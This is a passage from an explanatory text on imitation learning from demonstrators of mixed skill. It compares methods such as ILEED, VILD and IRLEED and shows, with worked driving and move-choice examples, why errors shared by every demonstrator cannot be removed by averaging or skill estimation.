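LEOS-IL still needs the demonstrators' names to learn its scores, but once the scores rank good pairs above bad ones, more accurate skill values do little to improve the policy.

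Beliaev and colleagues found that ILEED learned better policies from groups of demonstrators it ranked more accurately. In Obstacles, the policy learned from the group that ILEED ranked perfectly had a return of 0.86, and the policy from the group with a ranking loss of 0.27 had a return of 0.73. But the first group's best demonstrator was also better, with a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.85. Two groups are too few to tell whether the accurate ranking or the better data produced the higher return.

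### Errors that everybody shares

Averaging over more people reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. Suppose every driver brakes 5 metres too late on average, and each also has an independent error of about 10 metres. Averaging ten drivers gives a typical error of 5.9 metres, and averaging a hundred gives 5.1. Neither more drivers nor better skill estimates can bring the error below 5 metres.

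This is because the recordings are equally likely under two descriptions. In one, the good policy brakes at the right point and every driver brakes late. In the other, the good policy brakes 5 metres later and every driver follows it with scattered errors. VILD and ILEED assume that errors centre on the shared policy, so they arrive at the second description. IRLEED could represent the first, but its penalty on private errors also favours the second. LEOS-IL can remove a mistake that weak drivers make more often than good ones, but not one that both make equally often.

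ILEED can learn a mistake even if not every demonstrator makes it. Suppose one person with a mixture weight of 0.95 makes the right move in a position with four legal moves, and several people with weights of 0.3 all make the same wrong move. Even if ILEED has learned these weights correctly from other positions, the data are more likely under a shared policy that picks the right move only when there are four or fewer weak players. With five, the data are 1.9 times as likely under a policy that picks the wrong move.

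The grid-world tests of ILEED and IRLEED could not reveal this weakness because their simulated demonstrators made independent errors. To detect shared errors, a learner needs information from outside the recordings, such as how well each attempt turned out or a correction from someone who doesn't make the same mistake.
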